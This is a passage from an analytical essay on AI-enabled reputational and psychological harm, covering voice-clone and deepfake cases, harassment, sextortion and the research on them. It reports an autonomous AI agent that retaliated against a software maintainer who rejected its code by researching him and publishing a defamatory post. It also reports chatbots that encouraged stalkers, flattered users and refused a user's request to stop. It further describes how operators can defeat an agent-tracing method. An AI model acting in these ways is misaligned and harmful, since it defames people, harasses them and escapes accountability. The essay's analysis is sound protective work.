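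The script would be slightly harder. Schools commonly put staff names on their websites, and a language model can produce educational jargon. The theme of the rant was also available to outsiders. Kushner reports that 80% of the school's white students were proficient in tenth-grade English, compared with only 40% of its Black students, and a forger could build a speech around that gap. An outsider would probably not have known that "DJ" was in trouble with the principal. That detail may have helped to persuade the staff, but most of the people who shared the clip had never heard of DJ.

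A grievance is different, because it gives someone a reason to attack but not the ability. A disgruntled parent has one too, and an AI agent working for that parent doesn't need its own. An agent with no instructions would have had no obvious reason to target Eiswert. Darien's grievance also worked against him, because it let Eiswert name him to detectives on the first day. If the attacker had been a stranger, police would have had no obvious suspect.

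Darien's position probably mattered most in choosing the first recipients. He emailed a colleague who had her own dispute with Eiswert and knew which student would spread the clip fastest. Neither fact would be in a staff directory. But the email came from a name the recipients didn't know, so they did not forward it out of trust in the sender. An outsider could have sent the same file from a similar email account to every teacher at the school, the Instagram account and the NAACP. An AI agent could do this in minutes, and only one recipient would have to pass it on.

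News organisations would probably not have done so, because a careful reporter asks the accused for comment, as the Banner's did. A crime page on Instagram seems more likely to have, but nobody knows how many anonymous clips such pages receive and ignore. A file sent to every inbox at once may also look more like a smear than a leak.

An agent would also need an email account and a way to pay for the cloning site. Darien's PayPal purchase and the recovery phone number on the email account both became evidence against him. A person who let an agent use his own payment account and phone number would leave the same trail unless he took more care.

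Farid says in NPR's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI to make his boss* that "anybody can create this stuff and they can weaponize it against anybody." The first half holds up well, but this case doesn't show that anybody can be a target for anybody, because the attacker worked at his victim's school. Education Week (2024) mentions another case with local attackers, in which high-school students in Carmel, New York, faked a video of a middle-school principal. Strangers may be unable to do this, or they may just seldom care enough about a school principal to try. If the second explanation is right, the absence of outsiders in these two cases is little evidence of how well the need for access would protect the next principal.

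## When a published falsehood damages a reputation and when it fails

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software volunteer who had rejected its code. Unlike Darien in Pikesville, the agent had no colleagues to phone and no inside knowledge. People still read the attack, but most of them did not turn against Shambaugh.

Reputational harm takes four steps:

1. Somebody makes the falsehood.
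2. It reaches people whose opinion matters to the target.
3. Enough of them believe it.
4. It outlasts the correction.

AI has made the first step very easy. It helps with part of the second, since an agent can find addresses and post in a hundred places, but it can't make anyone read the result or pass it on. The third step, belief, depends partly on how good the fake is, which AI improves, and partly on what the audience already thinks of the target and the source. The attacker has least control over the fourth step, because the target, reporters, platforms and courts can all intervene.

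A target can suffer even if some of these steps fail. The Pikesville principal lost his post within a day, so a correction three months later could only limit how long the harm lasted. Some falsehoods, including fabricated sexual images, can hurt people even when nobody believes them.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

Shambaugh helps run matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets people give an agent a personality and leave it to work online. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib's rules require a human who understands each contribution, and because he had written up this task to give beginners practice.

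Within about 40 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent had published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping. It had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information. The post, about 1,100 words long, attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, called it discrimination, and got some facts wrong. The agent then added a link to the post, with the comment "Judge the code, not the coder," to the public discussion of the rejected code.

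That comment completed the second step, because other maintainers and contributors read these discussions, and they are the people whose opinion matters to a software volunteer. The agent already had an account on the site, so the only access it needed was a comment box.

Getting readers to believe the agent's claims was harder. The comment drew 7 thumbs up, 245 thumbs down and 59 laughing faces, and the agent later posted an apology. The attack also failed to pressure Shambaugh into accepting the code. Nobody merged it, and after further discussion the maintainers decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having.

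The agent's post was more persuasive to people further from the dispute. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts about the affair, Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet sided with the agent. The figure is very rough because it is his own impression of comments about himself. He also noticed that people generally supported the agent where someone had linked directly to its blog, and not where readers had started from his account or the full discussion. If he is right, what people believed depended heavily on which version they read first.

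Shambaugh was in an unusually good position to respond. He recognised that an AI agent had written the attack, so he didn't fear an obsessive stranger. He had already removed his details from data brokers, and he had several free hours that day to write a reply. Reporters at Ars Technica and at 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, drew on his blog, so many of their readers saw the accusation alongside his reply. Much of the attack's publicity came from his own account of it. Someone who writes less well, or who is at work all day, might have had to choose between staying silent and drawing attention to the accusation.

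The post did him little damage. He told Weiss (2026), in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that it hadn't bothered him personally, though he worried about strangers reading it and getting the wrong idea.

### How much the agent did by itself

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later and described the agent as a social experiment in which it was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and manage itself. The operator's messages were mostly five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, and claimed to have told the agent afterwards only to act more professionally. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

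The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality. It included the lines "Your a scientific programming God!" and "Don't stand down", as well as instructions to support free speech and not to be an asshole. It contained no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. His best evidence is a log showing that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack about eight hours in. The research and long posts also came faster than a person could have produced them.

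This almost rules out a human typing everything. It is much weaker evidence on whether the agent acted alone or was told to, because a single message saying "write something about this man" would have left the same log. Shambaugh has to rely on weaker signs there. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling, and its personality file fits what it did. But the operator is anonymous, gave what Shambaugh calls a half-hearted apology, and could have made up the file. The programmer Willison (2026), in a post also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this alone, but noted that an owner could easily prompt one to do it.

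Shambaugh argues that it hardly matters to future targets whether an operator directed the attack or the agent started it, since personal attacks have become easy either way. That is mostly right, but different people would be at risk in each case. Operators would target people whom somebody already dislikes, while an agent acting on its own could target anyone who obstructs its task, even if no human bears a grudge.

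### A second falsehood, with no attacker

Ars Technica, a technology news site, covered the story and attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One of the reporters, Benj Edwards, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase for the original text. The site withdrew the article the same day, and its editor apologised publicly.

The invented sentences were bland and probably did Shambaugh no harm. Readers were much more likely to believe them than the agent's post, though, because they appeared in a publication that readers trust. They were also corrected much faster. Shambaugh cites the episode as an example of reputation working properly. The site had a reputation to protect, as more than 1,300 comments on its statement made clear. The agent had no reputation to lose, and its operator was hiding.

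### Whether people can hear that a voice is fake

A written accusation shows only that somebody made it, while a recording seems to be evidence. It therefore matters how well people can detect a fake recording by ear, and several recent experiments have measured this.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 Americans with a commercial tool. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time, compared with 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real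 voices, where guessing would give 50%.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) ran the pairing test on a larger scale, with 1,290 listeners and recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone to be the same speaker in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two real clips of one person from different occasions. People's voices vary from day to day, and listeners often mistake the variation for a different speaker. A listener who doubts a clone because the voice sounds different would therefore doubt a real recording nearly as often.

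Other studies also find that people often fail to detect cloned voices. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%. The lowest figure it reports is 16%, for clips that mix real and fake speech, which a forger could make by editing a genuine recording. Giving people examples beforehand helps only slightly, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners to simulated scam calls were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than chance, but there were only 22 of them. However, in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) did not find that clones sound more real than human voices, an effect earlier research had found for AI-generated faces.

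The detection rates are probably higher than the public would achieve in daily life, because people in an experiment who have to label voices as real or fake are listening for fakes, and people scrolling through a feed usually aren't. But Barrington and colleagues used clips that averaged about five seconds, and found that longer ones were easier to judge. A coworker who hears a full minute and knows how the speaker talks has more evidence to judge by.

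### Whether a warning undoes the damage

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested how much it helps to tell viewers that a video is fake, in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, participants watched what looked like secret footage of a local official admitting to a bribe. In the third, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake, meaning AI-made footage of something that never happened. Others saw a real video of an actor reading the same script, in some cases with the same warning, which was then false.

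The table gives the share of viewers who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | Warning | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | None | not tested | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Fake | "This is a deepfake" | 53.3% | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | not tested | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | "This is a deepfake" (false) | not tested | 65.8% | 78.9% |

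In the first two experiments, a comparison group watched the official's video with noise over the confession, and only 10% to 12% of them gave that answer. So the warning removed a good part of the fake's effect but still left about half of viewers persuaded. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain this, because in the first experiment 54% of those who agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to find the official guilty.

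The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story they were supposed to judge. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. People might be more careful when judging a real neighbour.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found a similar pattern in two experiments of 1,250 people each. In their fake video, an invented witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced belief in his guilt, but not to the level of people who had never seen the video. In the second experiment, some viewers also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the convictions cut the video's effect by only about half, compared with unwarned viewers who believed she was a respected doctor. The politician never appears in the video, so an attacker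 using this method wouldn't need a sample of the target's voice or face.

Corrections sometimes work much better. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave people 27 statements about a man named John, including one damaging accusation, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and later withdrew it. People fully discounted the accusation in two of the three experiments, but it still affected their opinion of John in the other.

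Spearing and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people prefer a discredited explanation to none. If the politician didn't commit the hit-and-run, the driver is unknown, whereas retracting the claim about John's affair leaves nothing unexplained. In earlier research on news events, supplying another cause could remove the lingering effect. This suggests that a target should not only prove a recording false but also say who made it and why. Shambaugh could do that on the first day, because "an AI agent wrote this after I rejected its code" accounts for the whole post. Eiswert also named a suspect on the first day, but the police took three months to back him up.

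All these warnings came just before the video, and participants could hardly miss them. Real corrections tend to come later and reach a different audience.

### What makes the later steps hard again

If almost anyone can make a convincing falsehood, a target's protection has to come from the other three steps. The most general protection is people's limited time. AI can multiply the number of accusations online but not the hours people spend reading them, so the average anonymous attack should find fewer readers as the number grows. This helps less when the attacker needs only a small audience, since a dozen colleagues or one employer who searches for the target's name may be enough. Lack of time also stops people from checking what they do read, as Shambaugh points out.

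People are less likely to believe a falsehood about someone with a good reputation. Shambaugh had years of public work and colleagues who knew him. Most people have a similar reputation among acquaintances but none among strangers, so future employers or people in a new town would believe a falsehood about them more readily.

Taking down a falsehood works best when it sits in one place and its host is willing to act. TikTok removed an account that had posted cloned recordings of Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, after the BBC investigated it. Once thousands of people have copied a clip, as in Pikesville, removing the first post achieves little. Takedown also destroys evidence. Shambaugh wanted a public record, so he asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, not to delete the agent's account.

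Defamation law can punish a falsehood and deter the next one, but it has gaps. Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't consider the agent's post libellous because its false parts did him no serious harm and some of the harmful parts were technically true. A skilled attacker could avoid libel in the same way. A claimant also has to identify someone to sue. To find the operator, Shambaugh would have had to get a court order against GitHub for an email address, then another against the email provider, and so on. He thinks this process, which can take a couple of years, may work against attackers who have a handful of targets each, but not against people running large numbers of agents.

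### Tracing an agent to its owner

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut for finding the account behind a harmful agent. Most capable agents run on a model hosted by a company, which logs what each customer's agent reads. The victim doesn't know which customer is responsible, and the company doesn't know about the harm. Under the proposal, an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would plant a marker where the agent will read it. It would then ask the model companies to search their logs for the marker within a short period around the time the agent read it. A match would identify the account.

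The simplest marker is a random reference code. This works almost perfectly when the operator isn't trying to hide, and Chocron and colleagues recovered every code they put into a conversation. A code would probably have worked on MJ Rathbun, which read and answered comments on GitHub. The operator had switched between models from several companies so that no single company saw everything, but one match at one company would have been enough.

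An operator who expects this can have software reword everything before the model reads it, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with certain habits of speech. They planted five such traits in each conversation and counted a match if at least three turned up in the log. This method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. If 10,000 other conversations took place at the same time, investigators would have about 150 innocent ones to rule out. A stricter test requiring six of nine traits would cut that to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations.

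A determined operator can evade the method more effectively if the rewording software has the full list of possible traits. When it had that list, recovery with five traits fell from 96.4% to 19.2%. Planting nine traits raised recovery to 84.7%. The rewording also doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. The experiments used synthetic conversations, saved web pages and practice hacking exercises, so nobody knows how well the method would work on a company's real logs.

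The method's largest gap is that it can't trace an agent whose owner runs the model on private hardware. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading hosted ones, and an attack on someone's character doesn't need the best model. Tracing would therefore catch careless owners and many lazy malicious ones, who together may be most of the owners involved, but it would do little against a patient attacker who can run a model on their own computer.

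### When the recording is real

Convincing fakes also help people who were recorded doing something wrong, because they can now say the recording is AI-generated without sounding absurd. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though it passed a detector. As an invented example, suppose 20 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake, and a detector catches 80% of fakes but wrongly flags 10% of genuine recordings. Then 4 fakes and 72 genuine recordings pass, so to the audience, a guilty person's denial has about a 5% chance of being true. If half of all such recordings are fake, that chance rises to 18% with the same detector.

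In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, falsely telling viewers that a real confession was a deepfake cut the share who found the official guilty based on it from 90% to 66%. For the influencer, the share fell only from 83% to 79%, and average belief in her guilt did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered belief in the official's guilt, for both the real video and the fake.

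Outside the laboratory, a denial can fail badly. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied the case of Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician who in July 2023 dismissed a genuine leaked recording of himself as AI-generated. Of the 105 most-liked comments on his statement, 91.4% expressed distrust of it and 1.9% expressed belief. Mohamed also studied comments on a fake recording of Sudan's army chief, and 82.1% of them expressed distrust of the recording. Only about a tenth of the reasons commenters gave concerned AI, while 37% concerned the man who had posted it.

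In both cases, people seem to have judged mainly by whom they already trusted. People who comment on political posts have strong views, so this may not apply to a dispute between neighbours. Many commenters who disbelieved Ardol argued that AI couldn't produce overlapping voices and inside jokes, which fewer people would say now.

Denying that a recording is real can be useful even if the denial convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about trials at the International Criminal Court. In an ordinary dispute, the person who made the recording might have to pay for a forensic report, and such reports can conflict, as those of the Pikesville experts did. The accused may also call that person a forger, which is itself a reputational attack and doesn't require fabricating anything.

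Cameras and phones that sign their recordings cryptographically would help, because a forger can't fake the signature. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most genuine recordings carry signatures, unsigned ones become easier to deny. An employee who secretly records an abusive manager on an old phone would then be less likely to be believed than today.

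## Psychological harm through messages, images and threats

A threat can frighten its target even if nobody else sees it, whereas an attack on someone's reputation fails if nobody else believes it. The harm chain may be as short as writing a message, delivering it and having the target read it, with no action needed from an employer, reporter or neighbour. The attacker needs the target's phone number, email address or an account that accepts messages from strangers, and most people give these out freely.

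The method also works without AI. Percy Bryant, a Mississippi man, called his victim about 600 times in one week and threatened to shoot the victim in the head. Whenever the victim blocked a number or an email address, Bryant got a new one, according to Boston 25 News' *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026). Access was hardly a bottleneck for him, so the access argument looks weak here. It is less clear what AI adds to a crime that anyone with a phone can commit.

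### Sustained harassment

A harasser needs a way to contact the target, something to say, and the patience to keep going. AI can write the messages and make much of that patience unnecessary. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on day-long workshops with 43 specialists in trust and safety, the work of keeping abuse off online platforms. The specialists said that someone who once messaged a few people by hand could now oversee a dashboard of chatbots messaging many more, with messages tailored to each person and in languages the attacker doesn't speak. One specialist in hate and harassment thought this was much cheaper than renting a troll farm, a business that pays people to post abuse.

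The workshops took place in Google's offices between March 2024 and January 2025 and were run mostly by Google researchers. They collected opinions and experiences rather than measurements, so they are better evidence of what specialists were seeing than of how much AI had increased it.

Volume also matters less when there is only one target. After 600 calls in a week, the victim's phone is already close to useless, so 6,000 calls would not be ten times worse. In the cases that have reached court, attackers with a personal grudge have mostly used AI for purposes other than increasing volume.

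Over 16 years, James Florence, an IT professional from Plymouth, Massachusetts, harassed more than a dozen women he knew. He used 62 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). Most of the harassment did not require modern AI. He hacked accounts, put women's faces on other people's bodies and, in 2017, posted an advertisement in one victim's name in Craigslist's casual-sex section. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, he also built at least three chatbots that impersonated her, as he admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025). If a user asked where she lived, a chatbot could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

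The advertisement and the chatbots were both meant to recruit strangers as proxies. The man who advertised his former girlfriend in 2009 had to personally text the man he chose, while Florence's chatbots could hold many such conversations when he was at work or asleep. Florence already had his victim's address and photographs, so AI saved him work he had long been able to do himself.

Brett Dadig, a self-described influencer from Pittsburgh, pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women, several of whom worked at gyms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). The indictment alleged that ChatGPT, which he called his "therapist" and "best friend", encouraged him to continue his threatening podcast and to visit more gyms to find women, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace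 the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports. If the indictment is right, the chatbot mainly gave him encouragement. It didn't give him much skill or any access to the women, since he still had to go to the gyms himself. We can't know whether he would have stopped without it.

A woman suing OpenAI under the name Jane Doe alleges that her former boyfriend had ChatGPT write dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her mental health. He then sent them to her family, friends and professional contacts, according to Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. People may find a report laid out like a psychologist's assessment harder to dismiss than a rambling letter from an angry ex.

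All these men knew their targets or had found them in person. That may partly reflect who gets caught, since police look at former partners first.

Blocking is the obvious defence, but it only stops people who give up. Darren Zhou, then an analyst at Goldman Sachs, kept contacting his former girlfriend through other numbers and accounts after she blocked him, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*. Two of Dadig's victims obtained protection orders, which he violated online and in person. Complaining to a platform is no more reliable. Twitter refused to remove an account Florence had made in one victim's name, and it was still visible in February 2025, five months after his arrest.

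Police eventually stopped these men, but Florence had been active since 2008. They reached Zhou much faster because he had told ChatGPT about plans to kill his former girlfriend over about two months, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Deputies arrested him in May 2026, and a judge later gave him eight years of probation. An attacker who confides in a hosted chatbot may therefore be creating evidence that the provider can report to police.

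Doe alleges in her lawsuit that this safeguard failed her. She says OpenAI suspended her former boyfriend's account after its systems flagged it, restored it after a human review, and did not follow up when she reported him. When an attacker runs a downloaded model, no company can flag or suspend their use.

### Fabricated sexual images

Making a convincing sexual fake of someone once took editing skill and a few hours, but now it takes only one ordinary photograph and an app. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots have opened this abuse to people with no technical skill by letting them ask for a picture in plain words. Kelley's specialists thought the range of victims had also widened, from celebrities to teachers, pupils and anybody with a photo online. One of them pointed out that a platform would probably act quickly for Taylor Swift but not for somebody unknown.

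James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, had more than 24 AI platforms and over 100 web-based models on his phone. Between December 2024 and June 2025, he sent at least six women harassing messages that included nude images of them, some real and some AI-made. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* reports that he also made pornographic videos that appeared to show one woman with her father and sent them to her co-workers.

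This hurt her whether or not her co-workers believed the videos, because she still had to face people who might have watched them. Fabricated sexual images can therefore do harm without being believed, whereas Shambaugh was protected because readers mostly rejected what the agent wrote about him.

Strahler also made abuse images using the faces of boys from his community. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law against publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged another man with a months-long cyberstalking campaign against a Georgia college student. The allegations include fake accounts, racist messages and AI-generated nudes (WSB-TV,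 *Man indicted in AI-fueled cyberstalking scheme targeting Georgia college student*, 2026).

Official figures cover children better than adults. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down child sexual abuse material, and the counselling service Childline run Report Remove, a helpline where under-18s can report sexual images of themselves. Three of the counts below are the IWF's, as reported by Infobae's *Las denuncias por material de abuso sexual infantil generado con IA* (2026), CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026) and ESCB, a British child-safeguarding site. The fourth is a count of reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States, from IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

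| Count | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI images of child sexual abuse (IWF) | about 4,500 in all of 2025 | 6,310 in the first half of 2026 |
| AI videos of child sexual abuse (IWF) | 13 in 2024 | 3,440 in 2025 |
| Under-18s' reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves (Report Remove) | 397 in all of 2025 | 420 in the first half of 2026 |
| Child exploitation reports with a link to generative AI (NCMEC) | about 4,700 in 2023 | over 400,000 in 2025 |

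The NCMEC row is the least informative, though it looks the most alarming. IBTimes UK reports that just over 7,000 of the 2025 reports involved people making or possessing AI abuse material, and just over 30,000 involved attempts to make it. Together these make up less than a tenth of the total, and changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the rise. The IWF's counts cover material its analysts checked, but AI can also generate images of children who don't exist.

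Report Remove is the best guide to the targeting of individual children, because the children who contact it have recognised themselves. Its 420 reports are few for a country the size of Britain, though its count includes only children who ask for help. By the end of June 2026, analysts had confirmed abuse imagery in 268 reports involving suspected fakes. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) describes AI material as still a relatively small proportion of all the reports the foundation handles.

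Only rough estimates exist for adults. In December 2025 Copyleaks, which makes software for detecting AI content, estimated that the chatbot Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, which would be more than 1,400 a day. Grok's developer, xAI, announced limits the following month.

Filters of this kind stop some attackers, but Kelley's specialists said that people could easily trick mainstream models into ignoring their safeguards, and that those who couldn't were moving to open-source models. Platforms find and remove known abuse images by matching a digital fingerprint called a hash. This worked tolerably when the same few hundred thousand pictures kept circulating, but an attacker with an image generator can replace each removed picture with a new one that has a new hash. Prosecution can stop the attacker as well as the image, but experts told Michigan Public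 (*Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI*, 2026) that such cases are increasingly difficult to bring.

### Extortion without a secret

A blackmailer traditionally needs a secret. In ordinary sextortion, the attacker poses as an admirer, persuades the target to send an intimate picture, and then threatens to show it to the target's friends and family. If a wary target never sends a picture, the attacker has no leverage. An attacker who can fabricate the picture from a public photograph doesn't need the target to send one. The attacker then only has to identify people whose opinion the target cares about, often through social media, and send the target a threat with a deadline.

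Strahler did this to one of the women. Court Watch, an outlet covering court records, has published his texts to her from the criminal complaint. He asked whether a picture was really her and demanded a photograph of her breasts within an hour. Otherwise, he wrote, her friends, family and co-workers would get the picture he already had. He also demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers, threatening to circulate fakes of their daughters. Strangers who had found the fakes Florence had made sent similar demands to one of his victims, a professor, and threatened to send the images to her colleagues and students.

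In these cases the attackers used a fake to demand a genuine image. If the target sends one, the attacker gains a real secret, which is harder to deny and can support further threats. The sceptic is right that an AI system can't produce a real secret about someone, but an attacker doesn't need one to start making threats.

Simple arithmetic shows why a threat based on a fake can work, and also why complying with it is a bad idea. Let L be how bad publication would be for the target, and C the cost of complying. Let p be the chance of publication if the target refuses, and q the chance if the target complies. Complying makes sense only if:

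(p − q) × L > C

L can be large whether or not the image is genuine, because it depends on what viewers would believe and how humiliated the target would feel. The weak point of the threat is q, the chance of publication if the target complies. Suppose a target thinks complying would cut the chance of publication from 80% to 20%, so p − q is 0.6. If the attacker will probably come back for more, q may really be 70%, and complying reduces the chance of publication by only a sixth as much as the target thought. An attacker could at least delete a genuine photograph, but deleting a fake achieves nothing when the attacker can make another from the same public picture.

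A frightened teenager with an hour to decide is unlikely to reason this way, which is presumably why attackers set such short deadlines. The Tennessee Bureau of Investigation's *TBI Warns of Growing Financial Sextortion Threat Targeting Children* likewise advises children to tell a trusted adult and never pay, because giving in almost always leads to more demands.

The Bureau also reports that NCMEC received over 50,000 reports of financially motivated sextortion in 2025, up from over 36,000 the year before. *The Trap Hidden in a Teen's DMs*, from the newsletter projectmilkcarton, notes that some of the rise is due to a 2024 law that requires American platforms to report more cases. In Britain, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online ‘sextortion’*, Report Remove confirmed abuse imagery in 1,175 reports from young people in 2025, more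 than a third of which involved sextortion. These totals include threats over genuine pictures, so they don't show how often attackers rely on fakes. But NCMEC lists threats to make fake pictures among its warning signs, and one of Kelley's specialists had helped a man whose blackmailer used an AI-generated image of him. The image was legal in the country that hosted it and came down only because it broke the platform's own rules.

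An attacker who no longer needs a secret mostly needs a private channel to the target, which platforms have some control over. In 2023, TikTok came up in 2% of sextortion reports to Canada's national tip line. In 2025 it expanded direct messages and let users exchange images, and its share that year was 27%. It has since reached 33%, according to América TeVé's *Medidas de compañías tecnológicas dificultan lucha contra extorsión sexual de adolescentes*. Other changes may have contributed, but such a large increase suggests that access still matters and that a design decision can give attackers that access.

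Once attackers have made contact, they increasingly move children to encrypted apps, where the platform can't read the messages. Scripps News' *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder* attributes part of a 19% fall in all reports of child sexual abuse material in 2024 to encryption, so the fall probably reflects less detection rather than less material.

Takedown is too slow to beat the one-hour deadline Strahler set. NCMEC can send platforms the hash of an image without anyone having to look at it, but projectmilkcarton reports that removal takes an average of 2.6 days after a notice.

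Disclosure can work faster, because the attacker has much less to threaten once the target has told the people who matter that a fake is coming. This should be easier with a fake than with a genuine picture, since the target has nothing to confess. Disclosure won't remove all the harm. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, about half of viewers still relied on a video after being warned that it was fake. Police and child-protection groups all recommend telling someone, but there seems to be no count of how often doing so ends the demands.

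### Whether targets can ignore it

Messages and images cause no direct physical injury, and a target can delete them. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that 48% of people worldwide have experienced online hate or harassment, and most of them presumably carried on much as before.

Deleting messages would not have done much to protect the professor whom Florence impersonated, because the senders might come to her house. She and her husband received about 60 messages and calls between January 2023 and August 2024, or only about three a month, according to Афиша Daily's *Американец сознался в киберпреследованиях*, which summarises reporting by the Guardian. But some of the strangers who had talked to the chatbots drove to the house and parked outside. The couple installed cameras and hung bells on the inside door handles, and she now carries pepper spray and knives.

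Another of Florence's victims had known him for nearly 20 years and considered him a close friend for much of that time. After learning of the fake accounts, she was nervous about going to the grocery store in case somebody there thought they had talked to her online. Florence has been in custody since September 2024, but many of his victims were still hearing from strangers in July 2025. The material he posted continues to attract harassers without any further effort from him, so the harassment can continue after an attacker loses interest or is jailed.

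Dadig's victims missed work and moved out of their homes, according to the indictment. In *AI Delusions Are Leading to Domestic Abuse, Harassment, and Stalking*, Dupré interviewed a woman whose former fiancé had become obsessed with ChatGPT's supposed diagnoses of her. He posted several videos and images about her each day, along with her personal details and her children's names, and she couldn't leave the house for months. Some teenagers have killed themselves after sextortion.

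These cases are weak evidence of how often harassment has lasting effects, because prosecutors and reporters pick out the worst ones. But they show that the effects can last for years and that the number of messages is a poor guide to the damage. For example, a dozen messages from people who know the target's address may be worse than 600 from someone who doesn't.

### When the chatbot talks to the target

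Every attacker discussed so far had to reach the target, but a chatbot's users open the conversation themselves, some of them every day, and many confide in it. If a chatbot's output is harmful, the difficulty of gaining access does not protect these users, because they have already provided it.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, one user reported telling a chatbot to stop during an intimate exchange and getting the reply that it would continue. Another described using a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. These self-reports can't show how common such experiences are, but they do show that a conversation the user chose to start can become hard to leave.

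Several lawsuits concern more serious harm. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) collects cases from the press, including a mother's wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. In another case, a family alleges that a chatbot told their teenage son that killing his parents was a "reasonable" response to limits on his screen time. Doe alleges in her lawsuit that OpenAI made ChatGPT dangerously sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users to keep them engaged, according to NDTV's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Encouraged Stalker Ex-Boyfriend To Harass Her*.

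Doe's complaint alleges careless design and ignored warnings, not that ChatGPT picked her out as a victim. A chatbot that agrees too readily with an unstable user can do great damage without targeting anyone. One of Kelley's extremism specialists described chatbots built to be supportive that had encouraged users towards carrying out an attack. Such cases show that chatbots have the access a deliberate attacker would need, but they are poor evidence that any chatbot has used it deliberately.

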